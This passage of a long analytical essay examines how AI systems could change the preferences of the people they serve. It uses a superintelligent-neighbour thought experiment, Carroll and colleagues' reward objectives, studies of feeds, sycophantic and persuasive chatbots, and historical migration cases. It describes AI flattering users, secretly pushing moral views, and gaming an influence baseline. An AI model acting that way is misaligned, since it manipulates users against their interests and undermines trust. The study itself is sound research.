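| The preferences they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run system's recommendations did best when judged by the users' preferences at the time, but were worth almost nothing when judged by their original preferences. Mara's table shows the same pattern. The penalised system also earned reward for choosing things that users would have liked with their original preferences, or with the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. This protected the old preferences but reduced engagement by about 30%, which a company might not accept.

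The simulation shows that a recommender system's reward can lead it to change what users want, but not how often this happens. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a simulated world in which changing users' preferences increased the reward, and real users may change in much more complicated ways. They also admit that their penalty would discourage some harmless or even good changes, because it applies to any unfamiliar change.

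A lasting change in someone's feed doesn't prove that the system changed what she wants, either. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a system that underestimates how much a user likes some topic and so rarely shows it to her, which gives her few chances to correct the estimate. If a temporary campaign puts more of the topic in her feed, her responses may correct the estimate, and the system may go on showing her the topic after the campaign ends. Suppose the neighbour shows Mara a week of films about crop science and she is still watching such films two years later. She may have acquired a taste for them, or the neighbour may have discovered one she already had, and her viewing record would look much the same in both cases.

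Users can also resist by sometimes ignoring recommendations to stop their preferences from drifting too far. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models this behavior and finds that, under some conditions, it leaves users better off even though they consume less. But resisting only helps people who notice the drift and still mind it.

### A model in which the AI can change the reward

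*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) begins with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. It isn't clear which request the assistant should follow. If its makers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. She would be truly satisfied, though her earlier self might be horrified.

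Most methods of training AI assume a single, fixed *reward function*, which is a rule for scoring what happens. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of them. In their notation,

R_θ(s, a, s′)

is the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to the AI's taking action a in situation s and bringing about situation s′. The AI's actions can change her state of mind as well as her situation. A state of mind here includes anything that affects her scores, so it covers beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues would like to keep these apart but doubt that anyone can do so reliably.

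They define influence by comparison with doing nothing. Call a rule for what the AI does in every situation a *policy*. A policy influences someone if

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

which means that her states of mind are likely to take a different course from the one they would have taken if the AI had done nothing. Accidental side effects count, and so do good effects. If the neighbour truthfully answers a letter from Mara and she warms to it slightly, it has influenced her, but few people would call that interference.

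A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by every reward function that the person could come to have. Mara's is an example. Suppose the neighbour must decide whether to show her its way of life, and we follow her for the next ten years. If it shows her, her preferences change before the first year begins, and she joins. If it doesn't, she stays at home and her preferences stay as they are. Multiplying the yearly scores by ten gives these totals:

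| What happens | By her preferences at the time | By her spring preferences | By her autumn preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The neighbour shows her, and she joins | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| The neighbour doesn't show her, and she stays | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| The neighbour shows her, but someone bars her from joining | 30 | 60 | 30 |

By her spring preferences the neighbour should leave her alone, and by her autumn preferences it should show her and let her join.

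Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious test for such cases. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if every reward function the person could come to have scores it at least as high as inaction. Showing Mara the neighbour's life scores 90 by her autumn preferences, compared with 30 for inaction, but it scores 20 by her spring preferences, compared with 60 for inaction, so it isn't unambiguously desirable.

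### Eight objectives for Mara

This test is part of one of eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. The table applies them to Mara, assuming that her preferences wouldn't have changed on their own.

| Objective | How it scores her life | Showing | Not showing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | By the preferences she has each year | 90 | 60 | Show her |
| Final | By the preferences she has at the end | 90 | 60 | Show her |
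| Initial | By the preferences she has at the start | 20 | 60 | Don't |
| Natural-shift | By the preferences she would have had each year under inaction | 20 | 60 | Don't |
| Constrained real-time | By the preferences she has each year, but the AI may not alter their course | Forbidden | 60 | Don't |
| Myopic | By her present preferences, looking one step ahead | 2 | 6 | Don't, if a step is a year of joining |
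| Privileged | By one set of preferences that somebody has picked as correct | 20 or 90 | 60 or 30 | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Best of the policies that pass the test of unambiguous desirability | Fails | Passes | Don't |

Recommender systems trained for long-run engagement roughly follow the real-time objective, because people click according to the preferences they have at the time. Adding up Mara's scores in this way also assumes that her spring and autumn units are the same size. Even if they are, the objective can favor actions that nobody wants. In one example, a person scores the AI's inaction at 5 and its influence at 0. Once influenced, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. She would rather the AI did nothing in both states of mind, but constant influence does better under the real-time objective because it scores 20 at nearly every step instead of 5. Giving her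 a drug she didn't want would also score well if it made everything, including the drug itself, seem better to her.

The final objective is even more permissive. Suppose Mara joined with her preferences unchanged and disliked nearly every day. If the neighbour altered her preferences on the last evening, her ten years would still score 90, because only her opinion at the end counts. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots resembles this objective. People rate an answer after reading all of it, so it can earn a high rating by flattering them or hiding something from them.

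Judging everything by a person's initial preferences can still do harm, even though it seems to remove any reason to change them, because somebody has to choose which moment counts as the start. If a council official measured Mara's preferences in autumn and gave her an assistant that served those preferences for ever, the assistant would try to stop her from becoming fond of home again. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*.

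The initial objective can also require a change. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became. Natural-shift reward has the same fault in his case, since he would have kept his ambition without the AI.

A myopic system avoids some of these problems by optimizing only for the next step, but a step can be very short. If the step is a month rather than a year, Mara may rate it simply as a pleasant holiday, and the system would send her without accounting for what she would be like afterwards. Similarly, an exaggerated clickbait headline gets the next click but makes the reader trust the site less. A system with a longer horizon would avoid such headlines, which is one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

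But a longer horizon gives influence more time to increase the total reward. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of this for cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, the real-time objective favours the change over a long enough horizon. Suppose the spring Mara objected so strongly to being changed that we subtracted 60 from the total for showing her. Each year of joining still adds 3 more than a year of staying, so the gain exceeds the penalty after twenty years.

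A company may also have a far-sighted system without knowing it. Suppose the system chooses one video at a time by predicting how long the user will keep watching in that session, and the company regularly retrains it on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this retraining eventually produces the same policy as training for the long run.

The ParetoUD objective is the most cautious, but it allows some influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Every version of Taylor thinks staying stuck is the worst outcome, so an AI may encourage either career. The neighbour could look for a similar option for Mara. If her parents could join her in the new life and she could have a seat on the town council, she might score that life at 7 by her spring preferences and 10 by her autumn ones. Ten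 years of it would then be worth 70 by her spring preferences and 100 by her autumn ones, compared with 60 and 30 for staying at home, so showing it to her would pass the ParetoUD test.

However, the test misses a loss in the third row of Mara's ten-year table, where the neighbour shows her its life and then shuts the gate. She stays at home, just as she would if it had left her alone, and either way that life is worth 60 by her spring preferences and 30 by her autumn ones. The test therefore permits the showing, even though it halves the value of her next ten years by the preferences she holds at the time. The test compares lives by one fixed set of preferences at a time, so it never counts the loss from moving her from one set to the other. We could fix this by letting Mara also score being shown the neighbour's life, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that reward functions might also evaluate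 changes from one reward function to another.

The test also becomes stricter as the AI becomes more powerful, because an action fails if the person would object to it in any state of mind that the AI could produce. Suppose the neighbour offers to cure the crop blight. Mara wants this in spring and would still want it in autumn. But if the neighbour could turn her into someone who loves blight, the cure fails the test because that version of her would object. If a superintelligence could give her almost any preferences, almost nothing it could do for her would be unambiguously desirable. It would be more sensible to leave out preferences that she would have only if the neighbour did something terrible to her, but then someone has to decide what counts as terrible.

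### One set of numbers and two stories

None of these objectives gives the right answer everywhere, and Carroll and colleagues argue that a better formula wouldn't solve the problem. They imagine Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he scores being left alone at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. Once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he scores being left alone at −100 and seeing more theories at 100. Over two steps, an AI maximizing the real-time objective leaves him alone, because that is worth 20 and showing him the theories is worth −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, it shows him the theories, because that is worth 100 and leaving him alone is worth 30.

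In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the sofa. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. Once energetic, she scores being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, and she also wants the trainer to nudge her the next time she is tired.

Most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, but many would want it to get Diana off the sofa. The numbers, the available actions and the effects of those actions are the same in both cases. A rule based only on these would treat Bob and Diana alike, so if both intuitions are right, it gives the wrong answer for one of them. Carroll and colleagues accept that nudging Diana may be paternalistic. For someone who thinks the AI should leave both of them alone, this pair is not a counterexample, but any other pair of stories with the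 same structure and different right answers would be enough for the argument.

Changing the earlier Bob's score to −1,000, on the grounds that he really hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, would not settle the disagreement. If he may make his score more extreme to win the argument, the later Bob may do the same, and neither has a reason to stop.

Suppose instead that Mara grew up in a town without music, and a month of listening made her so fond of it that home now seems dull. Her scores for staying and joining change just as they did after her visit. Or suppose the neighbour put something in her tea each morning that made her feel wonderful whenever she thought about joining, and her scores changed in the same way. Both changes are acceptable under the real-time objective but not under the initial one. We would probably say that the music enlightened her and the tea corrupted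 her, but we can't tell which happened from any sum of her scores.

One could object that these descriptions leave out important facts, such as that Bob's theories are false, that exercise does make Diana feel better, and that nobody told Mara about the tea. Carroll and colleagues reply that measuring everything relevant and putting it into a reward function would be very hard in practice. Adding facts about which beliefs are true would help in Bob's case, because an AI could score his life as he would if his beliefs were correct, but it wouldn't help if the tea left all Mara's beliefs accurate and changed only what she cared about. For that we would need to record how the change came about and whether she could have stopped it. A model that included those facts could distinguish the music from the tea, but someone would first have to decide which facts matter, and Christman, Mele and Ammann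 disagree about that.

### Limiting how far and how fast preferences move

If we can't agree on which changes are good, we might at least keep them small and slow. Kanwal and Tran find the test of unambiguous desirability too conservative, since it would often tell an AI to do nothing. They regard influence as unavoidable and not bad in itself, and propose several limits on it. One of them, *bounded influence*, compares a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with her expected preferences under a baseline policy. The distance between them at time t is Δ(t). They require

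Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

where B is a budget for the whole period. To limit the speed of change, they also require Δ(t) to stay below a fixed maximum at every step.

Kanwal and Tran do not specify how to measure distance. For Mara, we can add up how far each score has moved. Her score for staying falls by 3 and her score for joining rises by 7, so her autumn preferences are 10 away from her spring ones. If the change happens at the start and lasts for ten years, it uses 10 a year, or 100 in total.

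Now suppose the neighbour spreads the change evenly over the ten years. The distances are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, which add up to 55. A budget of 60 would rule out the sudden change and allow the gradual one. This seems to help Mara, because she now stops preferring home after four years, instead of after twelve days as she did during the month's visit. She has much longer to notice the change and to decide, while she still prefers home, whether she wants it to continue.

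However, the speed limit as Kanwal and Tran write it restricts how far Mara is from the baseline rather than how far she moved in the last step. If the maximum is 2, she can never get more than 2 away from her spring preferences, even over fifty years. To limit speed alone, the rule would have to cap the difference between one year's distance and the next year's.

The budget also most restricts the changes that are most likely to be learning. Elster counted lasting as one sign that a person had learned something, but a preference that lasts uses some of the budget every year, while a craze that moves Mara the full distance and disappears after two years uses only 20.

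Because the formula compares *expected* preferences, it can also miss large changes. Suppose a visit is equally likely to raise Mara's score for joining by 2 or to lower it by 2. Her expected score stays the same, so Δ is zero. Δ could also be zero for a feed that pushed half its users to the political left and half to the right, which is close to what the simulated recommender did. Comparing all the possible outcomes and their probabilities would fix this.

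Kanwal and Tran handle new information better than a simple cap would. They separate beliefs from preferences and add a rule that an AI shouldn't make a person's factual errors worse. If Mara's scores change only because she learns that the neighbour has cured the blight, her preferences haven't changed and none of the budget is used. This works only if someone can tell a change in belief from a change in preference, which is difficult from the outside.

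The cap applies equally to the music and the tea, since both move Mara by 10. It also applies whether or not a change was overdue. A man who gives up a lifelong contempt for women may move further than someone who takes up a new hobby, but we wouldn't want an AI to slow him down for that reason. Kanwal and Tran concede that using a world without intervention as the baseline works badly when people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. A cap makes most sense as a precaution when nobody can yet say whether a change is good and the change would be hard to reverse. Mara's decision to join is such a case, and a whole town's decision may be one too.

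### What counts as doing nothing

Both the definition of influence and the cap depend on knowing what would have happened otherwise. Researchers disagree about which baseline to use even for social media, and have compared recommender systems with random recommendations, a feed that shows the newest posts first, other recommender systems and no platform at all. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI with a human tutor. By the same reasoning, we might compare Mara's month with a month in another human town. If the other town would have moved her preferences by 4, only the remaining 6 would count as the neighbour's influence.

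The neighbour's situation is harder because people can see the neighbour whatever it does. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that merely introducing a powerful optimiser into a society is an intervention, since its presence changes what people can observe and which options they have. On this view, the proper baseline is a world without the neighbour. Carroll and colleagues also describe unambiguous desirability as an improvement over the system not existing. That baseline makes sense for an app that a company hasn't released yet, but a civilization across the river has no such choice because it is already there.

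We could instead say that the neighbour does nothing if it carries on with its own life in plain view. But then putting up a fence to hide its lights would count as influence, because people's preferences would develop differently than they would have without the fence, and the constrained real-time objective would forbid it. If the baseline is a neighbour that nobody can see, the objective would forbid letting the lights show.

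The choice also changes the arithmetic. Suppose that if the neighbour only leaves its lights on, Mara will gradually become curious, and after five years she will have her autumn preferences and join of her own accord. Natural-shift reward now scores the first five years by her spring preferences and the last five by her autumn ones. Showing her at once scores 5 × 2 + 5 × 9 = 55, while waiting scores 5 × 6 + 5 × 9 = 75. Waiting is still better, but by 20 instead of 40. The visit also uses half as much of Kanwal and Tran's budget, since after five years she would have had the same preferences anyway.

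Carroll and colleagues advise extra caution about influence where it is especially hard to say what would count as inaction. The neighbour could also exploit this difficulty by making its lights brighter. If the lights would win Mara over in one year instead of five, the gap falls to 4 and the visit uses only a tenth of the original budget. Brighter lights therefore make the neighbour's visits appear to change people less. A social media company could do the same by treating its present feed as the baseline for its next one. The human domain would therefore be wise to choose the baseline itself, before the neighbour decides how bright its lights should be.

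## What experiments with feeds and chatbots have measured

People's preferences change even when nobody is trying to change them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much by asking people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and the same six pairs appeared twice in every session. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and changed their answer to the same pair about 6 to 20% of the time. They changed their answers less often when nearly every consideration favoured one patient.

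Some of these changes were probably slips of attention, but others may have been real changes of mind. Many participants based their choices on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may just have been tired. Keswani and colleagues admit that they can't tell which from the choices alone.

An experiment on influence needs a comparison group because people also change their minds for other reasons. Suppose 1,000 people say whether they would join the neighbour, and a week later 75 have switched from no to yes and 75 from yes to no, leaving the totals unchanged. If another 1,000 people watch the neighbour's films that week, and 110 switch to yes and 70 to no, the films have probably won over about 40 people. Nobody can tell which 40, since many of the 110 would have switched anyway. So an experiment could show that visits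 like Mara's change people without showing that her visit changed her.

### Switching a feed on and off

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which lists the newest posts first, in place of the usual algorithmic one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that these users saw quite different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. But they had already been using the algorithmic feed, and any effect it had already had on their opinions might have persisted after the switch.

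Gauthier and colleagues therefore tested both directions on X, formerly Twitter. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed, so the experiment tested switching the algorithm on for that group and off for the rest. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with similar users who kept their original feed.

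| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Conservative opinions on policy and current news overall | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Party loyalty and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithmic feed off had no statistically significant effects. Switching it on had small effects, since a shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. About 25% of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

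Engagement measures how much people used X, not how much they wanted to. Of the measures here, policy priorities come closest to preferences, because participants ranked the issues that mattered most to them. Opinions about Trump and the war in Ukraine mix values with beliefs about what happened. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to shift.

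If the algorithm had changed its regular users' opinions, switching it off for seven weeks didn't change them back. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people keep following such accounts after they switch it off. The chronological feeds of users who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched. So although Elster counted persistence as a sign of learning, it has a simpler explanation here. Similarly, if the neighbour's screens went dark after a year, many viewers would still be exchanging letters with friends across the river.

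The experiment also never turned the algorithmic feed on and then off for the same person. That feed is X's default, so people on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it and may react differently from other users. A proper test of reversal would turn the algorithmic feed on, turn it off again, and remove the accounts people had started following while it was on.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

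Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether a chatbot can shift people's values without recommending anything. They had 200 American adults write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when your partner likes the city you live in now. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about what mattered to them. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbots had instructions to help people think and not to tell them what to do. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations.

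People who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal goals such as success, and less to their ties with others, than the readers did. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot, which is at least three times the shift in opinions on X. But it had almost vanished by the third dilemma, later in the same half-hour session, so it doesn't count as a lasting change in what people care about. Such a brief shift could still affect a decision made before it fades, for example if the neighbour asked visitors to sign up as soon as the tour ended.

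A persuasive chatbot had longer-lasting effects in a small study by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to change their ratings. For four other acts, they had neutral conversations with a different chatbot. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if a rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

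When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and was 7.0 about two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though only 26 people were in that comparison. Ratings in the neutral condition hardly moved. Participants liked both chatbots about equally, and Teng and colleagues infer that they didn't notice the attempt to influence them. This doesn't quite follow, because people can like someone even when they notice that person trying to persuade them.

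The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this drift as the explanation. A more serious limitation is that the follow-up asked about the same acts, so participants may have remembered their conclusions about the manager without caring any more or less about fairness. Their views on how severely to punish the acts also changed much less consistently. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma and new questions each time, so their participants had no earlier answer to remember.

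### Coming to prefer an AI to a person

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people chose whether to share a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their choice, for five minutes of text chat. The final analysis included 944 people. Among those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person.

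About 68% of the people who talked to an AI for five minutes had chosen one beforehand, and that share hardly rose afterwards. Among those who talked to a stranger, the share who preferred an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the gap between the two groups therefore came from people who warmed to talking to strangers, and little of it from people who came to want an AI more. One likely reason is that the strangers were less judgemental than participants had expected. If so, the participants' preferences changed because a belief had changed, much as Mara's might if she found out that the neighbour's newcomers have close friends.

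Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day study with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose an AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The researchers assigned topics at random. Interest in talking to an AI rose by 11.6 percentage points among people who discussed personal matters and fell by 1.2 points among those who discussed impersonal ones. This comparison is more informative than the overall rise because both groups used ChatGPT every day. It still relies on what people said they would choose, and nobody checked whom they actually turned to.

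Trying something new can also make people less satisfied with what they already have. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal problems every other day with a *sycophantic* AI, which agreed with them. Others talked to a neutral AI, a challenging one or none. People usually prefer to take such problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (about 0.19 standard deviations) among those who used the sycophantic AI than among those who used the neutral one.

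The people with the sycophantic AI also rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI, though both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The difference seems to come from comparison, because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how well understood people felt by the AI relative to other humans. This is some evidence for the contrast effect Sobel described, but the difference of about 0.2 points is much smaller than the fall in Mara's score for home.

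### Wanting more and liking less

Psychologists distinguish between *liking* something, which is the pleasure it gives, and *wanting* it, which is the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a person can want something without liking it, as when a gambler no longer enjoys gambling but can't stay away. A person's preferences may follow her wanting more closely than her liking. If Mara came to want the neighbour's life more while enjoying it less, her 9 for joining would be poor evidence that the life was good for her.

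*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that looked for this separation. In the trial, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers varied the AI's friendliness by adding a pattern, called a *steering vector*, to its internal activity at different strengths. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and distant.

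In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people tired of the warm versions and partly because they came to find the cold ones more engaging. As the weeks passed, people felt sadder when their conversations ended, and those with a warm version were about 6 points sadder on average than those with a cold one. By the end, people with a warm version also scored about 6 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future, but their emotional and social health was no better.

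Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting had risen over the month.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting did not rise | 13.8% | 18.1% |

The finding that 23% of people came to want the AI more and like it less is less alarming than it sounds, because about a quarter would have done so if liking and wanting had each gone up or down at random. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one. The difference was one more for every 11 when the researchers compared emotional conversations with a warm version to political conversations with a cold one.

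Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting, since people can be sad to leave a job they would never go back to. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI. People who had used a warm version said they wanted more AI companionship, which is stronger evidence. In a separate trial with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect on that desire a month later, so the effect seems to depend on repeated conversations.

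### High ratings for conversations that may mislead

In *Who's in Charge?*, an observational study of ordinary chatbot use, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They used AI to flag conversations that could lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't authentically their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. They call all three *disempowerment*.

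The most common severe problem was a potential to distort beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of them daily. The risk was much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% of which had at least a moderate potential for one of the three problems.

Signs that harm had happened were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user had acted against her own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers found no clear case of an inauthentic value judgement in this sample. This isn't very reassuring, because a transcript rarely shows what someone valued beforehand, and a person whose values have changed may see nothing wrong with the change.

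Sharma and colleagues also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their values or made inauthentic value judgements, but this was to be expected because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's regret.

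This was an observational study, so it can't show that Claude caused the false beliefs, and people who rate conversations may not be typical. But it gives us a reason to be wary of satisfaction surveys. If the neighbour reported that 95% of its visitors were delighted, that figure would include any who hadn't realised it had misled them.

### What people ask for and what they choose

There is little evidence on whether people want AI to influence them at all. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed short answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, and no other value came up in as many as a quarter. Those who wanted truthfulness disagreed about what it meant. Some wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some to hear unpopular views.

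The question didn't mention influence, and people had only a few sentences to say whatever came to mind, so we can't treat silence about it as consent. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also counted remarks about influence and bias together. More usefully, people often distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do if someone asks. A visitor might accept the neighbour's help in changing her tastes if she had asked for it, but object if she had only asked for a tour.

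What people choose may also differ from what they say they want. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who valued objective advice were more likely to choose the challenging one. The result suggests that a neighbour which let visitors pick their own guides would end up with many agreeable ones. Preferring a sycophantic AI need not conflict with the demand for truthfulness, since an AI can agree with someone without lying to her.

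### From a few hours to a whole month

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, even someone who talked to the AI for ten minutes every weekday spent only about three and a half hours with it, whereas Mara would be awake for about 480 hours during a month with the neighbour. Most of the measured effects were small. The systems were also far weaker than a superintelligence, and the model Kirk and colleagues used was much smaller than the leading ones of its time. No one in these experiments was deciding whether to leave home for good.

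The neighbour would probably have larger effects, but we can't estimate them by multiplying these results by the extra hours of exposure. Attachment to the AI was highest with a moderately warm version and lower with the warmest, so increasing an influence doesn't always increase its effect. A superintelligence could find the degree of warmth that works best on each visitor, and could renew any effect that fades. But a person deciding where to spend the rest of her life would presumably think harder than someone paid $12 an hour to fill in a questionnaire.

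We also know very little about how long such changes last. Teng and colleagues followed people for about two weeks after a conversation, and Kirk and colleagues for a month. Both periods are much shorter than the five years we imagined waiting before checking whether Mara still wanted to join.

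## What happened when people met richer societies

The longest chatbot trial lasted about a month, and no participants were deciding where to live. Contact between richer and poorer societies has lasted years or decades, and people have had to decide whether to emigrate or go home. But researchers didn't randomly assign people to either society, so it is harder to tell what caused what.

### An island that voted to go home

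Tristan da Cunha is a remote British island in the South Atlantic. In October 1961 a volcano erupted beside its only village, and ships took all 260 or so inhabitants to safety and then to England. According to Peaceful Societies, a website that summarises the sociologist Peter Munch's account, they found jobs, got credit, learned to use modern appliances and began wearing modern clothes. The British government seems to have concluded that they had settled in for good.

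By April 1962 the islanders were asking to go back and threatening a stay-in strike, according to *Wish to Return* (1962) in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. That same week the minister responsible told Parliament he believed "some" of them would like to return, according to Hansard (1962), the official record. In July his successor said the best course was for them to stay in Britain. He thought the volcano might erupt again and that it would be hard to provide decent living conditions on the island, according to Hansard. After officials failed to answer their petitions, the islanders decided at a meeting to raise the money for an advance party themselves. Adults then voted 148 to 5 in a secret ballot to return, according to Time's *Tristan Da Cunha*. The government gave way, and most of the islanders were home by the end of 1963.

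Few events in history come as close to Mill's test as this vote. The voters had all lived on the island and spent about a year in England, and 97% of them preferred the island, which surely counts as "almost all". Anyone who thinks Mara's autumn preference must be right because she has seen both sides should also accept that life on Tristan was better than life in England.

The islanders' reasons were mixed. *Time* describes a man who couldn't see why he had to keep paying instalments on the same thing, and another who thought it unfair that different jobs paid different wages, because his time was worth as much as anyone else's. On Tristan, everyone at the crayfish cannery had earned the same. Edinburgh Guide's *Tristan da Cunha Thirty Years After the Volcano* adds that the winter was bitter, that youths mugged a one-armed islander, and that newspapers mocked the islanders' clothes and dialect.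 An islander who had never left could have learned about the mugging and the weather from a letter. The complaint about wages is different because it depends on a belief in equality that goes back to the first settlers and that a year in England had evidently not changed.

The islanders also saw England in bad conditions, living in a disused air force camp during an unusually cold winter. This could have biased them against English life, whereas Mara could have been biased in favor of her hosts' way of life if they chose the best month of the year to impress her.

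Still, their wish to go home can't have been sour grapes, because England was open to them and their own government was urging them to stay. An earlier generation had also chosen the island in 1906, when most of the islanders turned down an offer of land in South Africa after a bad year. The islanders of 1962 made the same choice after experiencing another way of life, which suggests that ignorance of the alternatives wasn't the main reason for the earlier refusal.

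But the people on the island in 1961 were not a random sample. About 70 of the 100 or so inhabitants emigrated in 1856 and 1857, so many of the people who might have preferred life elsewhere had left a century before the vote, and their descendants did not take part in it.

The ballot may also exaggerate how many people preferred the island for its own sake. Imagine an islander who rates life on Tristan 7 if everyone goes back, life in England 8 if everyone stays, and life in England 4 if she stays without the others. If she expects the others to leave, she votes to leave too, because 7 is more than 4, even though she would be happier if everyone stayed. We can't tell from the vote of 148 to 5 how many of the 148 were like her.

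People's choices after 1963 are better evidence on this point because each family decided for itself. Wace and Holdgate, in *Man and Nature in the Tristan da Cunha Islands*, report that a few families emigrated to Britain again and that others came back. They don't say how many, but the island's population recovered to about 250. Some people evidently preferred England, or found when they got home that they missed it.

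After the islanders returned, wages rose, housing improved, and the island got a small harbour and motor boats with fibreglass hulls. Wace and Holdgate also mention greater material expectations, which they attribute to increased contact with the outside world, including trade that had begun before the eruption. So contact seems to have changed what people wanted from life on Tristan without making most of them want to live anywhere else. Similarly, Mara might come home from the neighbour wanting better medicine and a shorter working week, but be no less attached to her town.

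### Captives, and a boy who kept the necklace

Writers were using stories like this long before 1961. In a 1753 letter to the English merchant Peter Collinson, Benjamin Franklin wrote that a Native American child brought up among the colonists would visit his relations once and never come back. He added that colonists who had been captured young by Native Americans and later ransomed by their friends soon grew disgusted with colonial life and escaped to the woods again.

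Franklin saw why he needed both halves. A preference for one's own kind could explain the first, but not the second, in which captives left their own kind. His argument has the same form as the exchange of visitors we imagined earlier. If both groups preferred the same life, neither novelty nor upbringing would explain it well.

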